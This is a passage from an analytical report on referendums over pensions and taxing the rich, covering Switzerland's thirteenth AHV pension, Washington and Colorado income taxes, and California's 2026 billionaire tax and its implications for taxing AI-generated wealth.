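In March 2024 Swiss voters approved an initiative to add a thirteenth payment each year to the AHV, the monthly state pension for retired people, a rise of about 8%. The initiative also protected the supplementary benefits that poorer pensioners receive, as Bundesamt für Sozialversicherungen's *Die finanziellen Auswirkungen der Initiative «Für ein besseres Leben im Alter»* (2024) explains. The Swiss trade union federation proposed it. The government, most of parliament and the right-wing Swiss People's Party (SVP) recommended a no vote. SVP's *Kurzargumentarium zur Volksabstimmung 13. AHV-Rente* (2024), a leaflet, warned that the payment would ruin the pension system.

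The measure won 58.25% of the vote and a majority of the cantons. Vaterland (2024), a Liechtenstein newspaper, reported the next day that the measure was the first expansion of the pension in about five decades and would cost an extra 4.2 billion francs a year from 2026. The newspaper wrote in a heading that the argument over funding was only beginning.

The Eidgenössisches Departement des Innern's *Umsetzung und Finanzierung der Initiative für eine 13. AHV-Rente* (2024), published in May, set out the government's options for funding. The government then asked parliament to raise value-added tax (VAT), a tax on consumption, in the Bundesrat's *Botschaft zur Umsetzung und Finanzierung der Initiative für eine 13. AHV-Rente* (2024). The Swiss constitution caps VAT rates, so an increase needs another public vote. Voters had therefore approved the benefit before anyone asked them to approve a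 tax to pay for it. As gfs.bern (2024), the institute that runs the official post-vote survey, pointed out, on the day they approved the benefit they also rejected a higher retirement age, which could have covered some of the cost.

The survey covered 3,277 people. Its summary, gfs.bern's *Riassunto dell'analisi VOX di marzo 2024* (2024), reports that a clear majority thought higher pensions were urgent because of inflation. Many also reasoned that if the government could find money for Ukraine, foreign aid and bank rescues, it could find some for pensioners. According to the full report, gfs.bern's *VOX-Analyse März 2024* (2024), about 10% of yes voters said they voted that way because they would benefit themselves. A few said they voted yes in reaction to a letter from former government ministers urging a no vote, because they felt the ministers had never had to live on a small pension.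 No voters mostly worried about higher VAT and payroll taxes and about the future of the pension system.

### Which explanation fits

Unclear funding alone cannot defeat a proposal, because the pension measure passed even though its funding was also left open. But the basic income would have cost about fifty times as much before savings, and it is much easier to believe that a government will find 4 billion francs than 208 billion. Voters may accept an unfunded promise when the amount seems similar to what the state already spends on other things.

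Dislike of unconditional payment explains the Swiss results well. Nobody expects pensioners to work, and most have paid into the system for decades, so the main argument against the basic income did not apply to them. It explains the Oregon result less well, because hardly anyone could stop working for $1,600 a year, and the tax seems to have turned more voters against the measure than the payment did.

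Voters also already knew the pension, which should have helped if they mainly feared the new. But familiarity alone wasn't enough. Universität Zürich's *Abstimmungsmonitor März 2024* (2024) notes that a very similar initiative to raise the same pension by 10% failed in September 2016. Voters had more reason to support an increase in 2024, because prices had risen sharply and the state had just helped to rescue Credit Suisse, one of the country's two largest banks.

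Government opposition was not decisive either, since the pension measure passed despite it. Trade union positions fit the results better. Swiss unions campaigned for the thirteenth pension payment, but no major Swiss union recommended a yes to the basic income in 2016, and most unions in Oregon opposed the rebate. The Swiss unions were cautious about the basic income because it would have replaced much of the existing social insurance, whereas the thirteenth payment only added to it. Union support does not guarantee success, though, since the unions had also backed the pension rise that failed in 2016.

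Five defeats and one victory are too few to separate these explanations, especially since three of the defeats were Swiss. The successful measure was cheaper, had a powerful sponsor, helped people past working age and came during inflation. Any one of these differences might explain its success. Only the two Swiss national votes have detailed surveys, and the reasons voters gave may partly repeat what they heard in the campaign.

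The 2016 survey asked voters about the organizers' argument that technology would destroy jobs and that a basic income would be a sensible response. Among yes voters, 78% agreed, compared with 18% of no voters. Colombo and colleagues note that it is unclear whether those who disagreed doubted that the jobs would disappear or that a basic income was the right remedy. Large job losses from AI could change the votes of people who doubted the jobs would disappear, but people who doubted the remedy might ask for better unemployment insurance instead.

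## Votes on taxing wealth and high incomes

Voters often reject taxes on millionaires, even though hardly any of them would ever pay one. If people voted only for their own financial benefit, such taxes would nearly always pass. The table lists thirteen votes in Switzerland and seven US states. Nine of the measures proposed to tax the rich more or cap their pay, and three of those passed.

| Year | Measure | Who would pay | Use of the money | Result |
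|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Washington: new income tax | Individuals with income above $200,000, couples above $400,000 | Education, health, cuts to other taxes | Failed |
| 2013 | Switzerland: top pay capped at 12 times a company's lowest wage | Highly paid managers | None raised | Failed |
| 2015 | Switzerland: 20% federal inheritance tax | Estates above 2 million francs | State pensions, cantons | Failed |
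| 2020 | Illinois: permission for graduated income tax rates | People with income above $250,000, under a separate law | General state budget | Failed |
| 2020 | Arizona: extra 3.5% income tax | Individuals with income above $250,000, couples above $500,000 | Schools and teachers' pay | Passed |
| 2021 | Switzerland: heavier tax on capital income (the "99% initiative") | People above a threshold left to a later law | Lower taxes on wages, social benefits | Failed |
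| 2022 | Massachusetts: extra 4% income tax | People with income above $1 million | Education and transportation | Passed |
| 2024 | Washington: repeal of the capital gains tax | People with gains above $250,000 pay the existing tax | Schools and child care | Failed |
| 2025 | Switzerland: 50% federal inheritance tax | Estates above 50 million francs | Climate policy | Failed |
| 2026 | Colorado: graduated income tax | Taxpayers with income above about $511,000 | Education, health care, early childhood | Passed |
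| 2026 | Washington: repeal of the income tax on high earners | Households with income above $1 million pay the existing tax | Education, health care, tax credits for low earners | Failed |
| 2026 | North Carolina: lower cap on income tax rates | Nobody | None raised | Passed |
| 2026 | Iowa: two-thirds of legislators needed to raise income taxes | Nobody | None raised | Passed |

### Washington's three votes

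Washington went without a personal income tax for nearly a century, although its voters approved one in 1932. The measure, which set rates from 1 to 7%, won 70% of the vote, but the state's Supreme Court struck it down the next year. The judges held that income is property, and the state constitution requires a uniform tax rate on property of the same class. Voters then rejected seven income tax measures in a row, according to Ballotpedia's *Washington voters decided on eight ballot measures related to personal income taxes* (2026). One of these, which 70% of voters opposed in 1944, resembled a guaranteed income for people who could not easily work. It would have taxed incomes at 3% to fund monthly payments to elderly, blind, disabled and widowed people.

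The seventh defeat came in 2010, when 64% of voters rejected Initiative 1098, the first measure in the table. It would have taxed high earners and cut property and business taxes, so many who voted against it would have paid less tax.

In 2021 Washington's legislature passed a narrower tax, 7% on capital gains, the profits people make when they sell shares and other investments. The tax exempts the first $250,000 of gains a year, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *WA voters reject Initiative 2109, hanging on to capital gains tax*. Opponents called it a disguised income tax, but the state's Supreme Court upheld it by seven votes to two. Brian Heywood, a hedge fund manager, then financed an initiative to repeal it. In November 2024 voters kept the tax by 64.11% to 35.89%, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Initiative 2109 (Capital gains tax)*.

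In March 2026 the legislature imposed a 9.9% tax on household income above $1 million. To do so, it had to amend a ban on income taxes that it had adopted two years earlier, after another of Heywood's initiatives. Bloomberg Government's *Washington State Millionaires' Tax Spared From Voter Referendum* (2026) put the number of affected taxpayers at about 30,000. Heywood's group collected more than 500,000 signatures for Initiative 645, which would have repealed the tax and banned all taxes on individual income, according to Mizes-Tan's *'Millionaires tax' repeal effort will hit Washington ballots this fall* (2026) and Ballotpedia. Voters rejected the initiative in November. With 33 of 39 counties reporting on election night, 58.1% had voted to keep the tax, according to OPB's *Washington voters likely to keep 'millionaires tax' after election night returns* (2026).

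The side defending existing law won all three votes. In 2026 the legislature helped put the tax's supporters on that side by declaring in the law that the tax was necessary for the support of the state government. Washington exempts such laws from referendums. *Washington Supreme Court bats down referendum attempt targeting income tax* (Cornfield and Goldstein-Street, 2026) reported that the justices upheld this language in May, which left opponents with an initiative that required twice as many signatures.

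The ruling also changed which outcome required a majority. A referendum petition would have suspended the tax until the election, and the tax would have needed a majority to take effect. Under an initiative, the tax remained law unless a majority voted to repeal it. If voters tend to favor whatever is already law, this difference may have added many votes for keeping the tax.

### Status-quo bias, changed opinion or a different tax

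Some simple arithmetic shows how large the lean would have to be. Suppose that support for taxing high earners has not changed since 2010, and that being the existing law is worth a fixed number of percentage points. In 2010, 36% voted for the tax when it was new. In 2026, about 58% voted for it when it was already law:

support − bonus = 36

support + bonus = 58

Support is then 47% and the bonus is 11 points, or 50% and 14 points using the 2024 result. Status-quo bias of that size could explain Washington's reversal even if nobody had changed their mind.

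Climate policy in the state followed the same pattern. Voters rejected a carbon fee in 2018 by 1,093,897 votes to 849,062, according to the unofficial count in Kitsap Daily News' *State initiative results*. In 2024, more than 60% voted against repealing a law that makes polluters pay for their emissions, according to Axios' *Measure to repeal Washington's cap-and-trade system fails* (2024). That law lets companies trade permits, which the fee would not have done.

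However, Washington's voters have sometimes opposed tax laws that were already in place. For some years the state held an advisory vote whenever the legislature raised a tax, asking voters to choose between "repealed" and "maintained". In 2012, 57.26% favored repealing a law that had ended a tax break for large banks, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Advisory Vote 1 / Senate Bill 6635*. In 2018 a majority favored repealing an extension of the state's oil spill tax. The votes were not binding, so people could protest without risk, and the ballot reminded them that the legislature had acted without a public vote. Even so, if voters were strongly attached to existing law, majorities should have chosen "maintained".

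The advisory votes also point to a simpler explanation for the three income and capital gains results. "No" won all three, and people who are unsure about a measure often vote no, which helps existing law even if they feel no attachment to it. The advisory ballots didn't offer "no" as an answer. Washington's voters do pass some initiatives, though. In 2024 they passed one of Heywood's four, on natural gas, and in 2026 they passed one on school athletics on the same day that they kept the income tax.

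Opinion may also have moved toward taxing high earners since 2010. Republicans did very well nationally in that year's election, as Democrats did in 2026. Legislators in other states evidently think that taxing high earners is now safe. Peck (2026), in *Tax the rich takes off, sort of*, noted that Maine, Rhode Island and Hawaii all raised income taxes on high earners in 2026. But Washington's own Democratic legislators seem to have doubted public support as late as 2024, when they adopted the income tax ban themselves instead of letting voters decide, perhaps because they expected it to pass.

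The 2026 tax also had a much higher threshold. It applied above $1 million, more than three times the 2010 threshold for an individual, which was $200,000, or roughly $300,000 in 2026 prices. There were about 30,000 affected taxpayers in 2026 and more than 3.2 million voters. *Washington's new state income tax must be repealed* (McIlwain, 2026), an opinion article by a venture capitalist, argued that the tax was written to spread beyond high earners. Voters who believed this would have had a personal reason to repeal the tax, but there were evidently too few of them to do so.

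The capital gains tax also had the advantage of already paying for schools. The Daily Herald's *Washington's capital gains tax survives repeal effort* reported that it raised about $786 million in 2023, and that repeal would cost the budget an estimated $2.2 billion over five fiscal years. Voting to keep a tax because schools depend on it is sensible rather than biased. It also fits Fernandez and Rodrik's argument that a reform can gain supporters once people see who benefits. Neither point applies to the income tax, which does not start until 2028 and so had not cost or benefited anyone by the time of the vote. The 2026 result is therefore better evidence than the 2024 one that either bias or a change in opinion influenced voters.

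Campaign money and ballot titles also favored existing law. In 2026 the campaign for the tax, financed by labor unions, raised more than three times as much as the campaign for repeal. After the 2024 votes, Heywood complained that the ballot titles were biased and that he had been outspent. According to The Columbian's *WA natural gas measure still close*, defenders of the climate law spent $8.7 million on television advertisements, and Heywood's group spent $850,000.

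Washington's ballots now also carry a one-sentence statement of how certain measures would affect the budget. The state first used these statements in 2024, on three of Heywood's four initiatives, according to Northwest Progressive Institute's *NPI thanks Washingtonians for rejecting three of four Brian Heywood initiatives*. Those three failed, and the one without a statement passed. The statements may have contributed to the defeats, but the initiatives covered different subjects, and the institute had campaigned for the statements and against the three initiatives. In 2026 the state's Supreme Court split four to four on removing Initiative 645's statement from the ballot, so it stayed, as OPB's *Voters will see statement on Washington income tax measure's budget effects* (2026) reported.

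Better data could separate these explanations. If pollsters had asked the same question every year, status-quo bias would have produced a jump in support soon after the governor signed the tax in March 2026, while a real change of opinion would have produced a gradual rise since 2010. A survey could test the effect of the tax's design by giving some people the 2010 threshold and others the 2026 one, and telling everyone that the tax was only a proposal.

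A lawsuit against the income tax may lead to a more realistic test. It is likely to reach the state's Supreme Court within about a year, and the 1933 ruling that income is property still stands. If the court strikes the tax down on that ground, supporters may have to ask voters to amend the constitution, and the state would have no income tax if they voted no. Approval would suggest that opinion has changed, while rejection would make status-quo bias a more likely explanation, though the campaign and turnout would again differ from those of earlier votes.

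### Colorado's graduated tax

Colorado voters passed Amendment 87 on the same day that Washington voters kept their state's tax. The amendment replaced a flat income tax of 4.4% with six rates between 3.7% and 8.4%. It received 51.7% of the vote, according to *Two Successful Ballot Measures Reverse Years of Education Funding Failures in Colorado* (Gonzales, 2026).

Most taxpayers get a cut, but a small one. The rate table in Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *Initiative 195 Fiscal Impact Statement* (2026) lowers the rate by 0.7 percentage points on the first $25,000 of taxable income and by 0.2 points on the next $75,000:

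0.7% × $25,000 + 0.2% × $75,000 = $175 + $150 = $325

Nobody saves more than $325 a year. The rate does not change between $100,000 and $500,000, then rises by three points. The saving is therefore used up after about $10,833 of further income ($325 ÷ 0.03), which gives the official break-even point of $510,834. Someone with a taxable income of $50,000 saves $225, and someone with $1 million pays $15,925 more.

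The state expects to raise nearly $2 billion in the first full fiscal year, with about 97% going to education, health care and early childhood programs and the rest to food assistance. The headline on the supporters' website, *Yes on 87* (Protect Colorado's Future, 2026), promised a tax cut to 97% of taxpayers, and a chart on the ballot showed that most people would save money.

In 2018, 53.57% of Colorado voters rejected Amendment 73, a similar measure without a broad tax cut that would have raised taxes on individuals earning more than $150,000, according to Ballotpedia's *Colorado voters will decide on a graduated income tax initiative* (2026). Gonzales quoted analysts who credited the 2026 result partly to a Democratic wave, but 2018 was also a strong year for Colorado's Democrats, so the 2026 measure's higher threshold and tax cut probably made some difference. The outgoing governor,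 Jared Polis, and his elected successor, Phil Weiser, both Democrats, opposed the 2026 measure, according to Alvarez's *Colorado's blue wave delivers historic income tax overhaul* (2026).

Conservatives also put a competing measure on the ballot to cap the rate at 4.4%. As in California, if both had passed, the one with more yes votes would have prevailed where they conflicted, but only the graduated tax passed.

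Existing law therefore does not always win, but status-quo bias could still exist, because a new measure can pass despite it if enough people support the measure. If the bias lowered support by 11 points, as in the Washington example, underlying support for Colorado's tax would have been about 63%. That is plausible, since Peck cited a Pew poll in which about 60% of Americans said it bothered them a lot that wealthy people don't pay their fair share.

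Coloradans have voted both to lower and to raise taxes. They cut the flat income tax in 2020 and again in 2022, when more than 65% voted for the cut (Draplin, *Colorado income tax cut measure wins big*). In 2025, 58% voted to limit tax deductions for households earning $300,000 or more to pay for free school meals (Bloomberg Government, *Coloradans Back Tax Hike for High Earners to Fund School Meals*, 2025).

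A second measure in November 2026, Proposition NN, let the state keep about $500 million next year that it would normally refund to taxpayers, with at least half going to schools. Many ordinary taxpayers gave up money under Proposition NN and gained a little under Amendment 87, yet Proposition NN won by the larger margin, 57% to 43%. The lack of much organized opposition must have helped, but these voters preferred better-funded schools to money for themselves. Oregon's voters, who turned down a yearly rebate in 2024, may have similar preferences. Lorena Garcia, a Democratic state representative who backed Amendment 87, told Gonzales that taxing the rich for its own sake motivates only some people and that "there has to be something beneficial that it pays for".

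Illinois voters rejected a similar offer in 2020, although most taxpayers there would also have paid the same or slightly less. The amendment only allowed graduated rates, and the rates were in an ordinary law that legislators could change later. Opponents warned that legislators would raise taxes on the middle class next. In Colorado the rates were part of the measure, and the state constitution requires another public vote before any increase. A sponsor of a tax on AI-generated wealth could include the same protection if voters worry about who will pay later.

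### Limits on future taxes

Voters in North Carolina and Iowa made it harder to raise income taxes. North Carolina lowered its constitutional cap on income tax rates from 7% to 3.5% for both individuals and companies. The individual rate is due to fall to 3.49% in 2027, so the legislature will have almost no room to raise it. Iowa will require a two-thirds vote in each chamber to raise income taxes, so 17 of its 50 senators will be able to block an increase. Neither measure changes anyone's tax bill right away (Marsden, 2026, *5 states vote for major changes to income tax*).

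Both amendments changed the constitution, but they also kept taxes at roughly their current level, so status-quo bias could have led people to vote for them. Voters do not support such limits everywhere. *Colorado, Washington, and California Voters Raise, Protect Funding for Critical Public Services*, a statement from the left-leaning Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, notes that Utah and Oklahoma rejected restrictions on raising revenue. In August, 83.32% of Missouri's voters refused to phase out the state's income tax.

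For AI-generated wealth, the timing of these limits may matter as much as their content. North Carolina's cap will apply to AI companies' profits, however large, and raising it will take another constitutional amendment. Opponents of higher taxes have a reason to get such caps passed early if they expect voters to want those taxes once AI has displaced many workers.

### Taxes on income and taxes on ownership

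Every tax on the rich that voters approved in the table was a tax on income. Massachusetts approved its tax with 52% of the vote. Arizona also approved one, but a court later struck it down. Washington's capital gains tax, which applies only when the owner sells an asset, was the closest thing to a tax on ownership that American voters in the table supported.

One likely reason is that a tax on ownership, unlike a tax on income, often falls on people who don't have the cash to pay it. Under the Swiss proposal of 2025, someone who inherited a company worth 150 million francs would owe half of the 100 million above the threshold, or 50 million francs. If the company earned 6 million a year, the heir would need all its profits for more than eight years to pay the tax, or would have to borrow or sell part of the company. Washington's tax avoids this problem because the people who owe it have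 just received the money. Sanders's bill avoids it by taking new shares from the company instead of cash, but this makes the government a part owner, which some voters may like even less than a tax.

The Swiss votes are weaker evidence against taxing ownership than they seem. Swiss cantons already tax residents' net wealth every year, so voters evidently accept such a tax when it is familiar. Voters also rejected the pay cap and the heavier tax on capital income, neither of which taxed ownership. They rejected the inheritance tax both in 2015, when the threshold was 2 million francs, and in 2025, when it was 50 million, though the later version also had a much higher rate and would have spent the money on climate policy instead of pensions. Many Swiss voters may dislike any new national tax on the rich.

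Most AI-generated wealth is in share prices, so taxes on high incomes would apply to the salaries and stock awards of AI researchers but not to most of the gains of the largest shareholders, who never have to sell their shares.

California is the closest comparison, because in November 2026 the same voters made higher income tax rates for top earners permanent and rejected a tax on billionaires' wealth. But the income tax rates were already in force and the wealth tax was new, so status-quo bias could explain part of the difference.

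## California's November 2026 vote on a billionaire tax

In November 2026 California voters rejected Proposition 40, a one-time tax on billionaires' wealth. The vote was the closest any electorate has come to voting on AI-generated wealth. According to the California Secretary of State's voter guide, many of the state's few hundred billionaires made their money as executives or investors in technology companies. When the campaign began, the state's billionaires included Google's founders Sergey Brin and Larry Page, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Technology founders and investors paid for most of the campaign against the tax. However, the tax would have covered fortunes from every industry, and the money would have gone mainly to health care rather than being paid to residents.

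### The terms of the tax

Proposition 40 would have taken 5% of a billionaire's entire net worth (assets minus debts), not just the part above $1 billion. It covered anyone who lived in California on January 1, 2026 and was worth more than $1 billion at the end of that year. The tax phased in between $1 billion and $1.1 billion, according to GrowSF's *Proposition 40* (2026), a guide from a San Francisco political group that opposed the measure. Someone with $1 billion would have owed nothing and someone with $1.1 billion would have owed $55 million, so each extra dollar in between would have added an average of 55 cents in tax.

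Because the residence date had passed, billionaires could not avoid the tax by moving during the campaign. But the plan was public before that date, and Brin and Page had started moving out of California by then, according to Newsweek's *California voters reject billionaire tax, exposing democratic divide* (2026). The California Budget Center, a research group, expected opponents to challenge the date in court.

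Valuing fortunes at the end of 2026 would have counted gains from the AI boom, including a California founder's share of that year's rise in Anthropic's value. If share prices had then fallen before the tax came due in 2027, the founder would have owed tax on wealth they no longer had.

A founder with $10 billion in shares would have owed $500 million. Raising that money would have meant selling about 5% of the shares, plus more to cover the income tax on the sale. Taxpayers could have paid in five yearly installments, with a 7.5% annual charge for the delay, according to Ballotpedia's *California billionaire's tax qualifies for the November ballot*.

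Some founders worried more about losing control of their companies. In October Meta disclosed that Zuckerberg had agreed to stay in California for eight years, barring "material unforeseen circumstances". In return he would get non-voting shares that he could sell to pay the tax without weakening his control. Huang, who faced a tax bill of roughly $8 billion, said he was "perfectly fine with it".

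The union SEIU-United Healthcare Workers West sponsored the tax to replace an estimated $100 billion in federal health funding that California will lose over five years. Health care would have received 90% of the revenue, and the rest would have gone to education, food assistance and the cost of running the tax.

### The rival measures

Building a Better California, a committee that Brin helped found, backed two other measures on the same ballot. One of them, Proposition 41, would have blocked Proposition 40, though it looked like a rule about efficient government. It would have required audits of new special taxes every four years. According to Ballotpedia, it would also have stopped the state from enforcing any new tax that was exempt from the constitutional limit on state spending, and Proposition 40 had that exemption.

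Proposition 42 bans new state taxes on the ownership of personal property, which in California law means everything people own except real estate. The text, reproduced in GrowSF's *Annotated Legal Text*, lists business interests, financial assets, digital assets and intellectual property. The measure also bans most retroactive taxes, including any that depend on where the taxpayer used to live. Either ban alone would have ruled out Proposition 40.

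Under another clause in Proposition 42, its ban would still have taken effect if both measures passed, Proposition 40 got more votes and a court later struck down Proposition 40.

Because the measure with more yes votes prevails in a conflict, the ban raised the support that the tax needed. In the count on November 9, Proposition 42 had 5,612,642 yes votes, and 10,948,382 people had voted on Proposition 40. If Proposition 42's total had stayed the same, the tax would have needed more than:

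5,612,642 ÷ 10,948,382 ≈ 51.3%

A majority of 50.5% would have lost.

### The campaign and the result

ABC News' *California voters reject measure to tax the wealth of billionaires* (2026) reports that the opposing committee raised more than $333 million, nearly a third of it from Brin, and that opponents overall raised about ten times as much as supporters. Lost Coast Outpost's *Tax the Rich -- Sometimes* (2026) later put the opposition's funds at $378 million, or about $65 for every vote against the tax.

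Brin's spending made financial sense if he expected to owe the tax. The union put his fortune at nearly $300 billion, so 5% would have been about $15 billion. According to *California Prop 40 results* (Backus, 2026), he gave $102 million, less than 1% of that. The donation was worth making if it cut his chance of owing the tax by one percentage point, though his move out of the state may already have done that. In the simplest models of majority voting, a rich minority has no defense once others agree to take its money, but in California the minority could afford to spend months trying to persuade the majority.

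The union had little money left to answer the opposition's advertisements and mailers, which claimed that the tax was a step toward taxing ordinary people's retirement accounts. The rival measures had forced it to spend most of its available money on gathering signatures, according to *California Voters Pass Ban on Wealth Taxes*, a Wall Street Journal report (Kiernan, 2026).

An October poll by the University of California, Berkeley found 45% of registered voters in favor of the tax, 43% against and 12% undecided. In the November 9 count, 47.1% of votes were for the tax and 52.9% against. If nobody who had already decided changed their mind, about 10 of the 12 undecided points went against the tax. This estimate is rough because the poll covered registered voters, some of whom did not vote.

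Californians voted on five statewide tax measures that day:

| Measure | Effect if passed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Proposition 3 | Makes higher income tax rates on top earners permanent | Passed |
| Proposition 40 | One-time 5% tax on billionaires' net worth | Failed, with 47.1% |
| Proposition 41 | Audits of new special taxes and a ban on some of them | Failed |
| Proposition 42 | Ban on new taxes on personal property and on most retroactive taxes | Passed, with 51.3% |
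| Proposition 43 | Two-thirds majority for local special taxes that citizens propose | Failed |

The percentages are not final, because the state has until December 11 to certify the results, according to CalMatters' *Live California election results* (2026).

An Associated Press survey of voters found a bigger divide by age than by income. Most voters under 30 supported the tax, and about 70% of those 65 or over opposed it. About half of voters with household incomes below $100,000 supported it, and nearly 60% of those with higher incomes opposed it. Hardly anyone in any of these groups would have paid the tax. Older voters may have been more receptive to the warning about retirement accounts, since they are the most likely to live on their savings. Many also get health coverage from Medicare, a federal program, so they had less to gain from extra state spending.

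### Whether money decided the result

The tax would have won a majority if about 315,000 people, just under 3% of those who voted on it, had switched from no to yes. The campaign could therefore have decided the result by persuading a small share of voters. Polls showed support falling by six points in the last two months. If advertising caused half of that fall, the tax would have won a majority without the advertising.

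But measures often lose support late in a campaign, even without a $378 million opposition campaign. In 2022, 57.6% of California voters rejected a tax on incomes above $2 million to pay for electric vehicles and wildfire control. An election analyst quoted by KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, thought the measure's odd mix of supporters had confused voters, since the ride-hailing company Lyft backed it and Governor Gavin Newsom did not. Newsom also opposed the billionaire tax in 2026, and the state's Democrats were divided over both measures.

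The spending did not get the opponents everything they wanted, either. Proposition 41 failed, although it had the same backers as Proposition 42. *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections* (Yu, Hwang and Kuang, 2026) reported that billionaires put $159 million into Proposition 42, which passed by less than three points. The obvious difference is that Proposition 42 offered people protection for their own savings, while Proposition 41 offered audits. The money probably worked best when it promoted a message like protecting people's savings.

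The official titles, neither of which mentioned billionaires, may also have helped the opponents. In the voter guide, the wealth tax was titled *Imposes One-Time Tax on Certain Taxpayers*, though its summary gave the $1 billion threshold. The ban was titled *Prohibits New State Personal Property Taxes and Certain Retroactive State Taxes*, which a voter could easily read as a promise not to tax their own belongings. Even a supporter conceded, in GrowSF's *Proposition 42*, that the list of protected assets "reads like their portfolios", referring to the technology founders who paid for the measure.

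### Whether voters preferred the taxes they already had

Status-quo bias fits the statewide results well. Voters kept the existing rates on high incomes, rejected a new tax and banned taxes that nobody was paying, so the five outcomes together left Californians paying the same state taxes as before.

California's results, unlike Washington's, can distinguish an attachment to current law from a habit of voting no when unsure. Voters first approved the higher income tax rates in 2012 and extended them for twelve years in 2016. The rates would have expired without Proposition 3, so keeping them required a yes vote, and the measure passed. A habit of voting no cannot explain that result, though it may explain why Propositions 41 and 43 failed.

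The earlier votes on high incomes mostly follow the same pattern. Voters extended the existing rates in 2016 with 63.3% in favor and rejected the new tax in 2022. The exception is 2012, when voters approved new rates, but the state faced automatic cuts to school budgets if they said no. In a newspaper column, *California's election featured a big showdown over taxes*, Walters (2026) called the 2026 results part of a long record of rejecting or limiting taxes at the ballot box. That is only partly right, because Californians have now voted for higher taxes on top earners three times.

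Status-quo bias is a weaker explanation for the new local taxes that voters approved on the same day. Bay Area voters approved taxes for public transit, and Los Angeles voters approved a half-cent sales tax for firefighting. Most of these voters will pay the taxes themselves, but they may have trusted that they would see what the money bought.

Adding back the 11 points from the Washington example would put underlying support for the billionaire tax at about 58%, but that figure depends on an assumption nobody has tested in California. Even if the figure is right, a one-time tax could never have benefited from familiarity, because it would have ended before voters got used to it.

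### Doubts about departures and design

Economists disagreed about whether the tax would leave the state better off. The Hoover Institution, a conservative-leaning research center at Stanford University, estimated that the tax would raise about $30 billion, partly because nearly 30% of the wealth it was meant to tax had already left the state. After counting the income tax that departing billionaires would no longer pay, Hoover estimated a net loss of $38.9 billion. A paper co-written by one of the measure's drafters estimated revenue of about $100 billion and found that California's billionaires pay only about $3.2 billion a year in state income tax.

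The two estimates imply very different losses of income tax. Hoover's figures require a total loss of almost $69 billion:

$30 billion + $38.9 billion = $68.9 billion

$68.9 billion ÷ $3.2 billion a year ≈ 21.5 years

Using the drafters' figure for how much income tax billionaires pay, the state would lose that much only if all of them stopped paying it for more than 21 years. The dispute was therefore about how much billionaires pay as well as how many would leave. The state's nonpartisan Legislative Analyst expected the tax to raise tens of billions of dollars and cause an ongoing loss of less than $1 billion a year. If the tax had raised only $30 billion, a loss of that size would have taken more than 30 years to cancel the gain.

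On the official estimate, departures alone were a weak reason to vote no. A stronger objection was that the tax would raise money for some public services while reducing it for others. Nearly all the revenue would have gone to health care, while a lasting fall in income tax revenue would have hurt the general budget, which pays for schools and other services. The measure also exempted its revenue from the rule that guarantees schools a share of state funds. Thad Kousser, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, called the focus on health care "an unforced error".

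The California Teachers Association opposed the tax, arguing that it would not provide lasting funding. Federal health cuts will indeed continue after the revenue from a one-time tax runs out. State associations of firefighters and construction unions also opposed it, while the state's main labor federation and the California Democratic Party supported it.

The medical groups' opposition is more surprising, because most of the money was for health care. Planned Parenthood, the California Medical Association, children's hospitals and primary care clinics all opposed the tax. Planned Parenthood and the doctors worried about how the state would divide the money and what would happen to the budget if many rich taxpayers left. They may have had other reasons, but it is hard to argue that they were just protecting billionaires when they were opposing extra money for their own field. Voters who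 trusted teachers and doctors had a sensible reason to vote no, even if they never looked at a revenue estimate.

Proposition 42, which bans nearly all new taxes of this kind, passed with 51.3% of the vote. Doubts about Proposition 40's design cannot explain that result, because a voter who disliked the one-time payment, the focus on health care or the use of a past date to determine residence could have rejected Proposition 40 and left the state free to write a better tax. Some voters may oppose taxing wealth in any form. Others may have wanted to be sure of defeating Proposition 40, or believed that their pensions were at risk. Newsom also endorsed the ban, although he favors a national minimum tax on people worth more than $100 million.

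Voters also never had the chance to approve a smaller tax. In June the union offered to withdraw its measure if Newsom supported a 2% tax through the legislature, and he refused. In Romer and Rosenthal's model, if rejecting a 5% tax means no tax at all, a median voter who rejects it must want a rate below 2.5%. A 2% tax could therefore have won, but this assumes voters cared only about the rate, and many objections concerned other parts of the measure.

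No published survey covers California voters' reasons in as much detail as the Swiss surveys cover those of Swiss voters. The most plausible explanation is that flaws in the tax's design split the groups that usually support taxes on the rich, and that opponents had enough money to make sure voters heard about the split. The margin was small enough that either factor could have decided the result.

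### What Proposition 42 means for a tax on AI shares

Proposition 42 closes off the most direct way for California to tax AI-generated wealth, because the new article of the state constitution bans taxes on owning shares, "whether held directly or indirectly". No court has interpreted the article yet, but its text suggests these effects:

| Possible measure | Effect of Proposition 42 |
|---|---|
| Tax on holding shares in AI companies, yearly or one-time | Banned |
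| Tax on the value of an AI model as intellectual property | Banned |
| Higher tax on gains when owners sell their shares | Allowed |
| Higher tax on AI companies' profits | Allowed |
| Tax on the rise in value of shares that owners have not sold | Unclear |
| Law requiring AI companies to issue new shares to the state | Unclear |
| Federal tax or fund | Unaffected |

The unclear cases depend on what counts as a tax on ownership. Supporters of a tax on unsold gains could call it an income tax, since it would apply only to the year's increase in value. Opponents would reply that the owner has received nothing and is being taxed only for still owning the shares. A state version of Sanders's plan would raise a similar dispute, since the company would owe the new shares because of the business it does, but existing shareholders would end up owning a smaller part of the company.

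The ban on retroactive taxes is broader, because it also covers income and profits. A measure that voters passed in November could not raise taxes on income from earlier that year. A new tax also could not apply based on where people lived on a past date, as Proposition 40 did. Founders would therefore have the whole campaign to move away before a tax took effect, making the flight that opponents warned about easier. The legislature can apply a tax retroactively by up to a year, but only in a declared emergency and only to pay for the response.

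Voters can undo all of this with another constitutional amendment, which needs only a simple majority. The text bans even later constitutional provisions from imposing such taxes, but a later majority can repeal that ban. A single initiative could probably repeal it and create a new tax. That initiative would need no more signatures than Proposition 40, which was also a constitutional amendment. The legislature has lost more power than voters have, because two-thirds of each house could previously have passed a tax on shares without a statewide vote and would now have to win one.

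The greater obstacle for a new initiative is political. If the union returns with a billionaire tax in 2028, as it has said it may, it would have to ask voters to repeal a measure officially named the Retirement and Personal Savings Protection Act. Opponents could truthfully say that the proposal removes a constitutional protection for pensions, even if the new tax applied only to billionaires. The union could respond by repealing the measure's ban only for fortunes above $1 billion.

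## Votes on sharing windfalls from oil, gold and other resources

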